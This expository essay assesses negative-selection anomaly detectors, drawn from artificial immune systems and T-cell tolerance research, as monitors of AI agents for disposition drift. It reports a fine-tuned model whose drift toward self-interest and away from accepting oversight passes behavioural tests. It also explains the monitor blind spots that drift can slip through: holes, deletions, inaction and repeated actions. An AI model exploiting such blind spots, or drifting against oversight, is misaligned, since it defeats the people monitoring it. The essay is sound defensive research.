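A language model's answers are not stable in this sense. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. How often a model gives each kind of answer is steadier. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each of 40 versions of two small models the same 180 questions twice. The questions tested whether a model would decline chances to expand its own resources or influence. The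 share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds, with no consistent rise or fall. Self for a language model would therefore have to be a statistical pattern with a margin for chance, which the 1994 algorithm does not provide.

Providers also change their products deliberately. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider alters settings or safety filters around the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes of the first kind to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from its context, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Users noticed that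 the agent had become worse, but Anthropic at first found their complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

An outside customer knows even less. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found that only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. None published enough for outsiders to verify that it was serving the model it had tested for safety. A company's detectors for a rented model may all start raising alarms at once, and the company would have no way to tell whether the agent had drifted or the provider had updated the model. A company that runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, with fixed instructions and settings, comes much closer to the stable self the method requires.

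### A clean start

The file also has to be clean at the start, because censoring discards every detector that would match a virus already in it.

Kaplan found that a language model can pass a behavioural test after its disposition has changed, so testing a model before recording its self set may not reveal the change. He trained copies of the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. When the model reasoned before answering, a copy trained on 75% harmful answers scored only 1.2 percentage points worse on the questions about resources and influence, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same copy scored 30 points worse. Readings of its activations had also shifted.

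An operator who recorded the answers the first copy gave with reasoning on as self would have started from a corrupted reference and seen no sign of trouble. If the operator later switched off reasoning to save money, the detectors might well raise an alarm, but the drift would seem to have begun on the day of the switch instead of during the training that caused it. Testing with reasoning both on and off, as Kaplan recommends, would have exposed this problem, but it would not rule out others.

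### Random changes

The formulas give the miss rate for a changed string drawn at random from all possible strings, but real changes are seldom random. D'haeseleer and colleagues observed that a virus, like a healthy program, consists of machine code, so its strings probably resemble self more than random strings do and are more likely to fall into holes. They advised calculating the miss rate from the changes the user expects, where these are known. This advice is sound, but it requires some idea of what an attack looks like, and much of the method's appeal was that it did not need one.

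Drift in language models does not appear to be random either. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of the disposition of a model trained on harmful medical advice. The overall score did not change, but the scores for self-interest and for accepting human oversight fell clearly. Detectors spread evenly across everything a model might do would mostly cover behavior that had not changed.

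Larger changes are easier to detect. An agent that has drifted usually acts on its new goal many times, and one match is enough to reveal the change, as with the Timid virus. But additional actions improve the chance of detection only if they differ from one another. If an agent repeats the same slightly altered action a hundred times and that action falls into a hole, the detectors miss it every time.

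The algorithm cannot detect deletions, because removing a string from the data adds no new string for a detector to match. It would miss drift through inaction for the same reason. The algorithm also ignores the order of the strings, so it would miss a virus assembled entirely from pieces of the program it infects. Forrest and colleagues thought such a virus would be very difficult to write, but as a precaution they proposed cutting the data into strings of a different length on each computer. A drifting agent could go undetected without any such skill, because it keeps using its usual tools. Longer strings would capture more of the order in which the agent uses them, but D'haeseleer and colleagues found that detectors take a great deal of computation to generate when both the strings and the required matches are long.

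## Why negative selection fails in large spaces

Each extra position a detector must match multiplies the number of detectors needed by roughly the size of the alphabet. The number roughly doubles for bits and grows about tenfold for decimal digits. *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (Kim and Bentley, 2001) measured the resulting computational burden using real network traffic. Earlier studies had reported promising results, but mostly with much smaller sets of self strings.

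### A test on network traffic

Their data came from a public research project and covered 15 to 20 minutes of traffic, plus four simulated intrusions such as password guessing. They described each connection by 33 fields, including its duration, the number of packets and any errors in how the two computers opened it. They divided the range of each continuous field into ten bands, so each connection became a string of 33 digits. A detector matched a connection if the two had the same values in at least r neighbouring fields, as in the 1994 rule.

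Kim and Bentley sorted the normal connections into 13 groups and chose one of the smaller ones, 192 connections to outside mail servers. They used 154 of these as the self set and kept the other 38 to test for false alarms.

Under the 1994 formulas, about 955 random candidates should have yielded 535 detectors at r = 4, enough to catch 80% of intrusions. The program ran for a day at that setting without producing any. The researchers then settled on r = 9, where finding a detector took an average of 2.6 candidates and about 70 seconds on a 400 MHz processor. A set of 1,000 detectors took about 20 hours.

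| Detectors | Intrusions caught (range over four types) | Random strings caught | False alarms on unseen normal connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% to 11.1% | 0.5% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 12.7% to 14.9% | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 14.1% to 15.9% | 2.3% | 12.6% |

These detectors flagged normal connections nearly as often as intrusions, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an intrusion. Going from 100 detectors to 1,000 raised the detection rate for each intrusion by between 4 and 5 percentage points, and raised the false positive rate by about the same amount. The false positive rate is rough because it is based on only 38 test connections, but nothing in the results suggests that more detectors would have separated normal connections from intrusions. Kim and Bentley suspected that the two kinds of connection shared many patterns.

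### The 1,429-year estimate

Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80% of intrusions would take 643,775,165 detectors, which their computer would have needed about 1,429 years to make. The formula printed in their own paper gives a much lower number. With strings of length l = 33, an alphabet of m = 10 symbols and r = 9, the probability that a detector matches a random string is

P_M ≈ 10^(−9) × (24 × 9/10 + 1) = 2.26 × 10^(−8)

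and the number of detectors for a miss rate of 20% is

N_R = −ln(0.2) / P_M = 1.609 / (2.26 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 71 million.

At 70 seconds each, these would take about 160 years. The published number is exactly ten times what the formula gives with the factor 9/10 left out, so a misplaced decimal point probably explains most of the difference.

Neither number is a good forecast, because the experiment contradicted the formula. At r = 9 the formula predicts that almost every candidate will survive censoring, but about 60% failed. It also predicts that 1,000 detectors will catch about 0.002% of random strings, but they caught a thousand times as many. Chance matches were evidently far more common than the formula assumes, probably because many of the fields took only a few distinct values.

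Even so, the growth is exponential. Computers are much faster than they were in 2001, but raising r from 9 to 12 would cancel a thousandfold increase in speed.

One way to avoid this problem is to record less. Steven Hofmeyr's earlier network detector had worked well with 49-bit strings that recorded only which two computers had connected and which service they used. Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, reports that this encoding reduced 2.3 million logged connections to 3,900 distinct strings. Kim and Bentley objected that such a detector cannot detect an intrusion inside an ordinary connection. A developer monitoring an AI agent faces the same choice. A log of tool names alone is short and repetitive, which keeps the self set small, but it does not show what the agent wrote in an email it was allowed to send.

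Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only filter out harmful detectors. This is closer to what the thymus does, since it removes dangerous T cells but does not select the most useful ones. To produce good detectors, Kim and Bentley proposed clonal selection, in which detectors that match intrusions multiply and mutate. But clonal selection needs intrusions to respond to, so it loses one advantage of the 1994 method, which needed no examples of intrusions.

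### Detectors shaped like balls

A second line of work dropped strings altogether. In the real-valued version of negative selection, an observation with n measurements is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A detector is a ball, or hypersphere, that raises an alarm for any point inside it. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade*, call this change a major breakthrough and name V-detector, which Ji and Dasgupta introduced in 2004, as its most influential form. V-detector makes balls of different sizes in four steps:

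1. It picks a random point in the cube.
2. If an existing detector contains the point, it counts a hit and picks another point.
3. If no detector contains the point, it measures the distance to the nearest self example and subtracts a small margin, the self radius. The result becomes the radius of a new detector centred on the point, unless the point is too close to self.
4. It stops after a long enough run of hits. For a target coverage of 99%, that means 100 hits since the last point that fell outside every detector.

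Negative selection works in two dimensions. In *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) placed nine self examples in a square, and V-detector covered most of the remaining area with 41 ball-shaped detectors. With a lower coverage target of 80%, the results became erratic, and two runs with identical settings produced 26 and 11 detectors.

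They then ran the algorithm on a well-known collection of network connections, KDD Cup 1999, which describes each connection by 41 fields. They drew 20 samples, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks, and trained every method on the normal connections only. V-detector had three competitors:

- **Self-detector** puts a ball around each normal example and raises an alarm for any point outside all of them.
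- **One-class support vector machine (SVM)** draws a boundary around the normal examples and leaves a chosen share of them outside. The examples that fix the boundary are its support vectors.
- **Parzen window** estimates how densely normal examples lie around a point and raises an alarm where the density is low.

| Method | Setting | Attacks detected (standard deviation) | False alarms | Detectors or support vectors |
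|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-detector | Self radius 0.000005 | 2.66% (8.35) | 0.00% | 1.37 |
| V-detector | Self radius 0.00001 | 2.40% (7.12) | 0.00% | 1.36 |
| V-detector | Self radius 0.00005 | 1.75% (6.05) | 0.00% | 1.39 |
| V-detector | Self radius 0.0001 | 1.58% (5.73) | 0.00% | 1.33 |
| V-detector | Self radius 0.05 | 1.21% (4.59) | 0.00% | 1.48 |
| V-detector | Self radius 0.1 | 0.65% (3.46) | 0.00% | 1.59 |
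| Self-detector | Radius 0.000005 to 0.05 (five settings, same result) | 100% (0.00) | 0.00% | 9,727 |
| Self-detector | Radius 0.1 | 99.99% (0.02) | 0.00% | 9,727 |
| One-class SVM | 0.5% of examples outside | 99.78% (0.03) | 0.05% | 55.70 |
| One-class SVM | 1% of examples outside | 99.82% (0.02) | 0.99% | 103.40 |
| One-class SVM | 5% of examples outside | 99.87% (0.02) | 4.95% | 491.15 |
| Parzen window | Threshold 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05 (same result) | 99.93% (0.02) | 0.00% | None |

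V-detector missed more than 97% of the attacks at every setting. It typically generated one or two detectors and then stopped because it estimated that they covered 99% of the cube.

The competitors' near-perfect scores are hard to trust because the test data included the training data, as Stibor, Timmis and Eckert acknowledge in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems* (2006). This overlap makes a false positive rate of zero almost meaningless. The self-detector method, for instance, cannot raise an alarm for an example at the centre of one of its own balls. Stibor's thesis tested the method on a small medical data set with four blood measurements per person. With a radius of 0.05, its false alarm rate was zero when it trained on all the normal examples, 24% when it trained on half of them and 48% when it trained on a quarter.

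Also, nearly 99% of the attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic, so a method could miss every other kind and still score close to 99%. But V-detector failed even though it had the same advantages as its competitors.

V-detector did much better on small problems. Stibor trained several methods on half of the *Iris virginica* examples, using four measurements per flower, and tested whether they could detect two other iris species. V-detector caught 94% of the flowers from the other species with 13% false alarms. A one-class SVM caught 79% with 10% false alarms, and a Parzen window caught 80% with 12%. The trouble on the network data therefore seems to come from the number of dimensions.

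The self radius is also hard to set without abnormal examples. On the blood measurements, the best radius for the self-detector method was 0.09 with a quarter of the normal examples, 0.06 with half and 0.01 or 0.02 with all of them. Stibor could find these values only because he also had blood samples from carriers of the disorder. In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) found that real-valued negative selection needs both normal and abnormal examples to be accurate, whereas a one-class SVM needs only normal ones. A developer who wants to detect drift that nobody has seen yet has no examples of it to tune the radius with.

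### Volume in many dimensions

A ball of radius r in n dimensions has the volume

V(n, r) = r^n × π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k. The largest ball that fits inside a cube with sides of length 1 has a radius of 1/2. Since the cube's volume is 1, the ball's volume is also the share of the cube that it fills.

| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball |
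|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 |
| 41 | 6.4 × 10^(−22) |
| 4,096 | 8.3 × 10^(−6110), or about 10^(−6109) |

A point lies inside this ball only if its squared distances from the centre along each dimension sum to at most 1/4. For a random point, each dimension adds 1/12 on average, so the average total reaches 1/4 in just three dimensions. It is 3.4 in 41 dimensions and 341 in 4,096. Covering the 41-dimensional cube would take at least 1.6 × 10²¹ balls of this size, even if none overlapped.

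V-detector's balls were far larger than this, so small volume cannot be the whole explanation. Stibor and colleagues give the example of a ball with a radius of 3, which has 51 billion times the volume of the 41-dimensional cube. They argue that it still leaves much of the cube uncovered, because most of a cube's volume lies in its corners. They also blame the algorithm's crude way of estimating coverage.

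This argument is weak, and V-detector's coverage estimate was probably about right. A random point in the cube is typically about 1.85 from the centre, so a ball of radius 3 around the centre contains nearly all of the cube's volume. The algorithm also stopped only after 100 random points in a row had landed inside its detectors, which would rarely happen if much of the cube were uncovered.

The better explanation is that the data occupy almost none of the volume. Stibor and colleagues found that the normal connections cluster in one part of the cube. A detector's radius is at most the distance from its random centre to the nearest normal example, so the detector can catch an attack only if the attack is closer to that centre than all 9,727 normal examples. Most attacks match normal traffic in most fields, and few meet this condition. A single detector can therefore cover 99% of the cube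 but catch only 3% of the attacks.

In high dimensions, small detectors fit into the gaps near self but cover almost none of the space, while large ones cover nearly all of it except the region containing the data. Drift would presumably lie in that region too, because a drifting agent still does most things as it did before.

### What this means for a model's activations

A layer of a small open-weight language model often has about 4,096 activations, so the last row of the table applies to filling the space around a model's normal activations with balls. No increase in computing power would make up for a factor of 10^6109.

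Distance also becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points in a unit square are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are close and others far apart. In 41 dimensions the average is 2.6 and the standard deviation 0.24. In 4,096 dimensions the average is 26.1 and the standard deviation is still 0.24, less than 1% of the distance. A small error in a detector's radius then makes it match almost nothing or almost everything. Stibor and colleagues discuss replacing Euclidean distance with another measure, but they know of no theory for choosing one to suit a given number of dimensions.

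Real activations are less difficult to work with than random points because they vary much more in some directions than in others. This helps detectors that describe where the normal examples are, as statistical detectors on model activations do, but not negative selection, which tries to cover everywhere else. Stibor argues that modeling the normal region makes more sense for anomaly detection in general, because that region is small and the space around it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

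Another approach is to compress the data first. Gupta and Dasgupta reduced 17 public data sets to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then ran V-detector. In their review, they report an average score of 0.77 for V-detector, where 1 is perfect, and 0.82 for isolation forest, the best of ten other methods. But the 17 scores they list for V-detector also average 0.82, so the two methods performed about equally well.

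V-detector thus works reasonably well once the problem has been reduced to two dimensions, but for monitoring, that reduction is the hard part. Standard t-SNE arranges a fixed set of points and has no rule for placing new ones, so a monitor could not apply it directly to activations as they arrive. Other techniques have such a rule, but a developer has to choose the two dimensions before any drift has occurred, and the drift may show up only in the dimensions left out.

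### Holes

Strings have no volume, but negative selection on strings has a comparable problem with holes, which are nonself strings that no valid detector can match. A nonself string is a hole if every substring of length r in it also occurs at the same position in some self string.

An agent's log can have holes too. Suppose a monitor records the agent's work in strings of three steps, with r = 2. In one normal session the agent reads a customer's record, writes a summary and saves it to disk. In another it reads a news page, writes a summary and emails it to an outside address. If the agent now reads a customer's record, writes a summary and emails it to an outside address, it may be leaking private data, but the session is a hole because both of its two-step pieces appear in normal sessions. With r = 3 a detector could catch it, but every other new combination of three steps would then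 count as nonself too, including the harmless ones.

Holes also allow the method to generalise. The self set never contains every normal case, and the missing ones cause false alarms unless they fall into holes. But a detector set with too many holes misses most of what it should catch. Ideally the holes lie close to the self examples, where the unrecorded normal cases are likely to be.

Stibor tested where the holes lie. He generated 1,000 points inside a simple shape, such as a circle or a rectangle, and wrote each point as 16 bits, eight for each coordinate. When the detector length r was below 8, the holes appeared in the wrong places, away from the shape, because a detector was too short to span a whole coordinate. When r was between 8 and 11, they appeared inside the shape, and r = 10 gave the best result. Above 11, the detectors began to cover the shape, which would cause false alarms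 on normal points.

The right r therefore depends on how the data are encoded. Real records combine fields of different lengths, and an r that is too specific for a short field can be too general for a long one. Stibor concluded that there may be no suitable r for such data.

One 1990s proposal for reducing holes was to rearrange the bits in a different order on each computer. Stibor tried 50 random orders on each of two data sets and found that the holes scattered across the whole space instead of gathering around self, and sometimes increased in number. Computers with different orders might still catch more intrusions as a group. But with the holes scattered, each computer's detectors would also cover unrecorded normal cases, and the group would produce the false alarms of all its members.

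### Negative selection without detectors

Every method of generating detectors that Stibor reviewed in 2006 needed time or memory that grew exponentially with r or with the size of the problem. For binary data with r = 64, that means on the order of 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion, operations. Stibor suspected that this growth was unavoidable. He showed how to translate the search for detectors into Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem with no known fast general solution method, but noted that this did not prove his suspicion.

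Elberfeld and Textor (2009), in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, got around the difficulty by not listing the detectors one by one. They proved that a program can build a compressed representation of all the valid detectors in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The program can then use this representation to classify new strings.

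The idea is easiest to see with r-chunk detectors, each of which specifies r symbols at one position and ignores the rest of the string. A chunk is a valid detector if no self string contains it at that position. A new string therefore matches some valid detector exactly when it contains, at some position, a chunk that no self string has there. A program can check this against a short list of the chunks that occur in self at each position. The result also holds for the r-contiguous detectors in the 1994 algorithm, though the task is harder because each detector is a full-length string that has to avoid self at every position.

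Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, made the method faster. They replaced the detectors with an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and ends by accepting or rejecting it. Its verdict is always the same as that of the full set of detectors. The time to build it grows in proportion to

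|S| × l × r × m

where |S| is the number of self strings, l their length and m the size of the alphabet. Classifying a string takes time proportional to its length. For Kim and Bentley's 154 training strings, with l = 33, r = 9 and m = 10, the product is about 457,000. Even if each unit stands for many machine instructions, that is very little work for a modern computer, and it replaces the 71 million detectors at 70 seconds each.

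*Negative Selection Algorithms Without Generating Detectors* (2010) shows that, for any type of detector on strings, a program can efficiently reproduce the verdict of the full set of detectors if and only if it can efficiently answer a related yes-or-no question. The paper also covers the case where the user wants only a limited number of detectors, which can be harder to compute.

The faster algorithms made a fair comparison with other methods possible for the first time. Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, tested them on 14 real-world sequence datasets. The competing methods used kernels (measures of similarity between sequences), finite state automata or the frequencies of short subsequences. Negative selection performed slightly better on average than any of them. Textor concluded that the common view of negative selection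 as uncompetitive may be wrong.

That conclusion is reasonable for strings, though the margin was small and the person who ran the test had helped invent the method. It does not conflict with the results on 41-dimensional data, because Stibor and colleagues tested balls in a continuous space, and Textor did not test balls or continuous spaces.

### What the repair leaves unsolved

The compressed method gives the same answers as a complete set of detectors, so it also makes the same errors. Kim and Bentley's 1,000 detectors were a small sample of the complete set for their data, and they flagged 12.6% of normal connections. The complete set would catch at least as many intrusions, but it would also flag at least as many normal connections. Scoring strings by their number of matches can reduce this problem, but Textor's guide, *Negative Selection Algorithms*, warns that counting r-contiguous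 detectors can still be too slow for big files and large alphabets. It suggests a score that is faster to compute, the length of the longest match with any valid detector, which often works about as well.

The holes also stay where they were, since they depend on r and on how the data are written as strings, and somebody still has to choose both. Kim and Bentley had already complained that a rule about neighbouring positions cannot capture a relation between two fields that are far apart in the record. Their choice of 33 fields in a particular order determined which relations their detectors could detect.

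This is manageable for an agent's tool calls. The calls come in a natural order, neighbouring calls often belong to the same piece of work, and a developer can use one symbol for each tool. Training time is proportional to the size of the alphabet, so even a few hundred tools would not be a serious obstacle. A developer could run the repaired algorithm on such a log today with little computation, and the main remaining problems would be holes and false alarms.

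Activations don't fit the method nearly as well. The compressed algorithm could process them as a string if each of the 4,096 numbers were recorded as high or low. But a network stores its activations in an arbitrary order, so a rule that looks for runs of neighbouring positions would find patterns that have no particular meaning. Leaving the activations as continuous numbers brings back the problem with the geometry of balls, which the work on strings doesn't address.

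Researchers have kept trying to improve the real-valued version. Gupta and Dasgupta list 25 notable variants from 2012 to 2020, many of which use genetic algorithms, clustering or other search methods to choose the detectors' positions and sizes. At least two train on examples of nonself as well as self, and the reviewers note that one optimised version runs into computational limits on data with more dimensions. The 2026 work on quantum genetic optimisation continues this effort. Better placement can reduce overlap, so fewer detectors are needed, but if the detectors are still balls that have to fill the space around self, their number still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

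## When a detector trained on examples of self generalises

Even a complete set of detectors raises false alarms on normal cases missing from its self set. A developer can't record every normal case, because an AI agent's acceptable behaviour includes its responses to requests that no user has made yet. The same problem arises in the thymus, where a developing T cell spends only a few days and meets only some of the body's peptides. Yet most people never develop an autoimmune disease.

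Mora and Walczak (2023), in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, cite an estimate that a T cell meets about 7,000 self-peptides in the thymus, or 2% to 10% of those the body can display. Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, give a higher estimate. A developing T cell is vulnerable to deletion for about two days and visits about five display cells an hour, or about 240 in total. Each display cell carries 100 to 3,000 different peptides, many of which also appear on other cells. Altogether, the T cell meets 20,000 to 200,000 of the roughly 426,000 self-peptides that one common type of MHC molecule can carry.

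Whether such a sample is enough depends on the task. *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* (Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues, 2020) separates tolerance of self from discrimination, in which T cells react more to foreign peptides than to self-peptides they never encountered in the thymus. A body with almost no T cells would have excellent tolerance but no discrimination. If many of its T cells were self-reactive, a body would have poor tolerance, but it could still discriminate as long as even more of them reacted to viruses.

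### Training on a page of English

Wortel and colleagues first tried negative selection on telling English from other languages, a problem that other algorithms can already solve. They cut books into strings of six characters, using the 26 letters and one sign for spaces and punctuation. Their detectors, which they call motifs, were all 387 million possible such strings. A motif reacted to a string if the two agreed in at least t neighbouring positions, which is the 1994 matching rule with t in place of r. Textor, a co-author, had helped develop the compressed representations that make such a large set manageable.

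The researchers took 500 strings from *Moby-Dick*, about a page of text, and deleted every motif that reacted to any of them. With t = 3, one string deletes about 1 motif in 5,000, so all 500 can delete at most 10%. Many of the remaining motifs still reacted to English. But when the researchers tested the surviving motifs on 50 new English strings and 50 strings of Xhosa, a South African language, the strings that drew the most reactions were mostly Xhosa.

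The method worked because English strings tend to share motifs with one another. A motif that reacts to an unseen English string is more likely than average to react to something on the training page too, and so to be removed before the test. To measure this overlap, the researchers linked any two strings that had at least five motifs per million in common. They then calculated concordance, the average share of a string's links that led to its own group. Concordance was 0.81 when the groups were English and Xhosa, and 0.5, the level expected by chance, when they were two random sets of English strings.

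The amount of cross-reactivity made the difference between success and failure.

| Positions that must agree (t) | Share of all motifs that one string deletes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Strings share motifs whatever their language, and training often deletes every motif |
| 3 | 0.02% | The surviving motifs react more to Xhosa than to unseen English |
| 6 | 1 in 387 million | Training affects only the exact strings on the page, so nothing generalises |

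Discrimination also required the two languages to differ. Across the languages tested, concordance predicted discrimination with a correlation of 0.987. The simulation could not distinguish unseen six-letter strings of *Moby-Dick* from those of the English Bible, even though the books have little content in common.

### Peptides from HIV

Wortel and colleagues then replaced the English strings with human peptides and the Xhosa strings with peptides from eight pathogens, including HIV, the Ebola virus and the malaria parasite. They set t to 4, so that each simulated receptor reacted to about 1 in 55,000 peptides, close to an experimental estimate of 1 in 30,000.

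The discrimination almost vanished. Concordance between human and pathogen peptides was barely higher than between two random sets of human peptides, and far lower than between modern and medieval English. Most HIV peptides had many human peptides as neighbours, and none had another HIV peptide as a neighbour. Larger random samples of self helped little, because any sample that removed receptors for unseen human peptides removed nearly as many receptors for HIV.

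A better choice of training peptides did help. Many human peptides belong to large clusters of similar sequences, and members of a cluster delete much the same receptors. A random sample therefore contains many near-duplicates and misses many peptides that have no close neighbours. The researchers used an optimisation program to find samples that deleted as many different self-reactive receptors as possible, and discrimination improved substantially. The thymus has no such program, but the best samples were rich in rare amino acids, and simply favouring peptides with rare amino acids also worked for all eight pathogens. Wortel and colleagues suggest that the molecules that prepare peptides for display in the thymus might favour such peptides. Nobody has tested this directly, because that would require controlling which peptides a living thymus displays.

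The researchers also set aside a random sample of human peptides, labelled it "foreign", and trained the simulation on a sample of the rest that favoured unusual peptides. The simulation still reacted more to the "foreign" peptides than to unseen self. Both groups came from the same source, so the difference must come from the choice of training peptides rather than anything foreign about the test peptides. The biased sample took the unusual peptides out of the self group and left mostly ordinary ones for the test, and training on similar peptides had already deleted the receptors for those. The "foreign" group kept its unusual members, and these drew the reactions. Favouring unusual examples is therefore a good way to cover self with a small sample, but a detector trained this way will still react to an unusual case that nobody included, whether or not it is harmful.

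### One tenth of the body's peptides

Meyer and colleagues ask how well negative selection protects the body from its own T cells. They start from two conditions that any learning system needs in order to generalise:

1. The training data and the later data come from the same distribution, or nearly so.
2. Similar cases usually have the same correct answer.

To check the first condition, they used the activity of the gene encoding each peptide to estimate the peptide's abundance in 29 human tissues and in the thymus cells that display peptides to T cells. The tissue and thymus estimates had a correlation of 0.76, and only 0.6% of the peptides were missing from the thymus. The thymus as a whole therefore displays nearly all of the peptides, although each T cell encounters only some of them.

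Cross-reactivity meets the second condition. The researchers used a program called BATMAN, which predicts whether a receptor that binds one peptide will also bind a variant of it. They set it so that a typical receptor binds about 1,000 of the 64 million possible sequences of six amino acids, the part of a peptide that matters most to a T cell. A receptor whose best match is a self-peptide binds 44 other self-peptides on average, compared with 12 if self-peptides were scattered at random among the possible sequences. A T cell that could attack the body can therefore be detected in the thymus if it encounters any one of dozens of self-peptides.

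In the model, a T cell meets k peptides at random, and abundant peptides turn up more often. If the peptides that its receptor can bind make up a share T of everything on display in the thymus, the T cell survives with probability

(1 − T)^k

With k = 100,000, a T cell whose targets make up one part in 100,000 of the display survives 37% of the time. If its targets make up one part in 10,000, it survives about once in 22,000 times. The damage that a survivor can do is P, the share of peptides in the rest of the body that it can bind. Because T and P tend to rise together, the most dangerous T cells are also the likeliest to die. Meyer and colleagues define protection as

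1 − (average P among survivors) / (average P before selection)

They found that meeting 5% of the different self-peptides gives more than 80% protection, 10% gives about 90%, and 23% gives more than 95%. They then removed parts of the model to see which mattered.

| Change to the model | Effect on protection |
|---|---|
| All peptides equally abundant in the thymus | 5% to 20% lower |
| Thymus abundances shuffled at random | 10% to 30% lower |
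| Self-peptides scattered at random among possible sequences | 15% to 30% lower |
| No cross-reactivity | Close to zero |

Cross-reactivity mattered most by far. Matching peptide abundances mattered less, probably because the shuffled thymus still displayed almost every peptide. Removing peptides altogether has worse effects. For example, in people with mutations in the AIRE gene, the immune system attacks several organs.

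In the model, the thymus deleted only 35% to 70% of self-reactive T cells, which is a separate measure from the 90% and is in line with the 37% to 75% that other studies have estimated. About 83% of all possible receptors bind at least one self-peptide, and roughly two thirds of the types that survive still can. These mostly bind scarce peptides, so they do little damage on average. The 90% also depends on how well BATMAN predicts binding. The version for this study was trained on only ten receptors and had an accuracy score of 0.70, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

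### Gaps in a memorised list

In *How Different are Self and Nonself?*, Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues (2026) give an account of T cells that seems to contradict all this. They find that human and pathogen peptides follow nearly identical distributions. Both use some sequences far more than others, and they favour the same ones. So no general rule about what a human peptide looks like could reliably separate the two. They argue that T cells can tell them apart only because self is a particular finite sample from that distribution, leaving gaps between its members that T cells can target.

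Human proteins contain about 11 million different sequences of nine amino acids, out of 512 billion possible ones, or about 1 in 46,000. A pathogen's peptides tend to fall in the same crowded regions of sequence space as the body's own, but they seldom match them exactly. T cells that recognise sequences close to self should therefore catch more pathogens than T cells that recognise sequences in distant, mostly empty regions. Tiffeau-Mayer and colleagues calculate that the best sensitivity is to sequences one or two substitutions away from self. They argue that memorising self and rejecting everything close to it suits the immune system, although in most learning problems this would be overfitting, and the system would wrongly reject new normal cases.

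Mora and Walczak had already concluded that T cells cannot learn self by rule and would have to learn it "by heart". They cite simulations by Wortel and colleagues and an earlier version of the work by Tiffeau-Mayer and colleagues, both of which found only tiny statistical differences between self and pathogens. They also argue that if a rule for recognising self existed, pathogens whose peptides obeyed it would escape attack and soon become common. But T cells don't seem to have time to memorise every self peptide, so Mora and Walczak doubt that negative selection alone can explain tolerance.

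Two proposed mechanisms could make up the difference. One is quorum sensing, in which an immune response starts only if enough T cells react to the same peptide. In one model, the best threshold is about 40 cells, because negative selection leaves 10 to 30 that react to a typical self-peptide, while 50 to 100 react to a foreign one. However, the number of T cells that react to a peptide varies widely even before selection. If 200 react to a certain self-peptide and selection removes half, the remaining 100 look like a response to a virus. The other mechanism is adaptation, in which regulatory T cells dampen the response to anything that stays constant, so the immune system reacts mainly to change.

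Experiments give mixed support to the idea that T cells are most sensitive close to self. In *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment*, Bourassa, Achar and colleagues (2025) describe a mutated tumour peptide that activates T cells 200 times as strongly as the normal version, despite a similar structure. They also note that not every single mutation has so large an effect, and that T cells respond to peptides along a continuum, with no sharp line between self and nonself. But *Amino Acid Similarity Accounts for T Cell Cross-Reactivity* reports that the HIV peptides that fail to provoke T cells tend to be those most similar to human ones, and the University of Notre Dame's *Too much like us* reports that most mutated tumour peptides fail to provoke a response for the same reason.

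These findings are compatible if sensitivity peaks at a short distance from self and falls off on both sides. Negative selection removes many of the receptors that would recognise peptides very close to self. There may also be few receptors for peptides far from self, because a T cell has to bind self weakly to survive its development. *Self-mediated positive selection of T cells sets an obstacle* proposes this second effect as one reason many foreign peptides provoke no response.

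### How far the results conflict

Meyer and colleagues measured tolerance, while Tiffeau-Mayer and colleagues studied discrimination. The protection score corresponds to how well a monitor avoids false alarms and doesn't measure its detection rate. A set of T cells that bound no self-peptide would score 100%, even if it could not bind any virus. Both results can therefore be true. Self-peptides are similar enough that exposure to a few produces tolerance of many, and some pathogen peptides are similar enough to self that they are tolerated too.

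The simulations by Wortel and colleagues fit this reading. They assumed about as much cross-reactivity as Meyer and colleagues did, but found random samples of self nearly useless because they tested whether T cells reacted more to HIV than to unseen self. Meyer and colleagues did check the effect on random peptides, and report that about as many receptors bind these after selection as before, while the typical self-peptide loses 14 in every 15 of the receptors that bind it. The result for random peptides looks too favourable, because the average peptide must lose about half its receptors in a model that deletes nearly half of all possible receptors. Random peptides are also an easier test than real pathogens, which are closer to self. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that generalising too far could hide pathogens.

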